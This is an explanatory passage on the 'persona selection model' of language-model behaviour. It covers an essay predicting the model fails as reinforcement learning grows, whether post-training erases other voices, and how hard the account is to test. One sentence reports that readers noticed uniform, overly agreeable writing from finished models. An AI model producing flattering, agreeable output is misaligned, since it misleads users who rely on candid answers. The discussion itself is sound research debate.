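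*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, accepts persona selection as roughly true of current models but expects it to fail as reinforcement learning grows. A model that trains heavily on problems with checkable answers learns to propose a solution, doubt it and try another, and the essay argues that this process has little to do with any character. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Persona Selection Model* suggests that large amounts of reinforcement learning might instead distort the existing persona without switching to a different one. Marks and colleagues already address such objections in the paper, where they write that their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, but agree that it could.

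The essay also argues that post-training removes the other characters, so a finished model can no longer write convincingly in other voices. The evidence so far suggests the loss is partial. Llama 3 70B fooled readers almost half the time, and the vectors for rudeness still worked in OLMo-3's finished version. But readers did notice uniform, overly agreeable writing, as one would expect if the other voices had weakened.

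The account's biggest weakness in explaining forum habits may be that it fits almost anything. Forums contain polite people, rude people, flatterers and pedants, so whatever an assistant does, somebody in the archive has done it. Saying that post-training selected that person explains the habit only after the fact. A useful test would be to name the character in advance and predict another of its traits. For instance, if an assistant restates questions because it is playing a patient forum regular, training it to stop should also change how patient it is.
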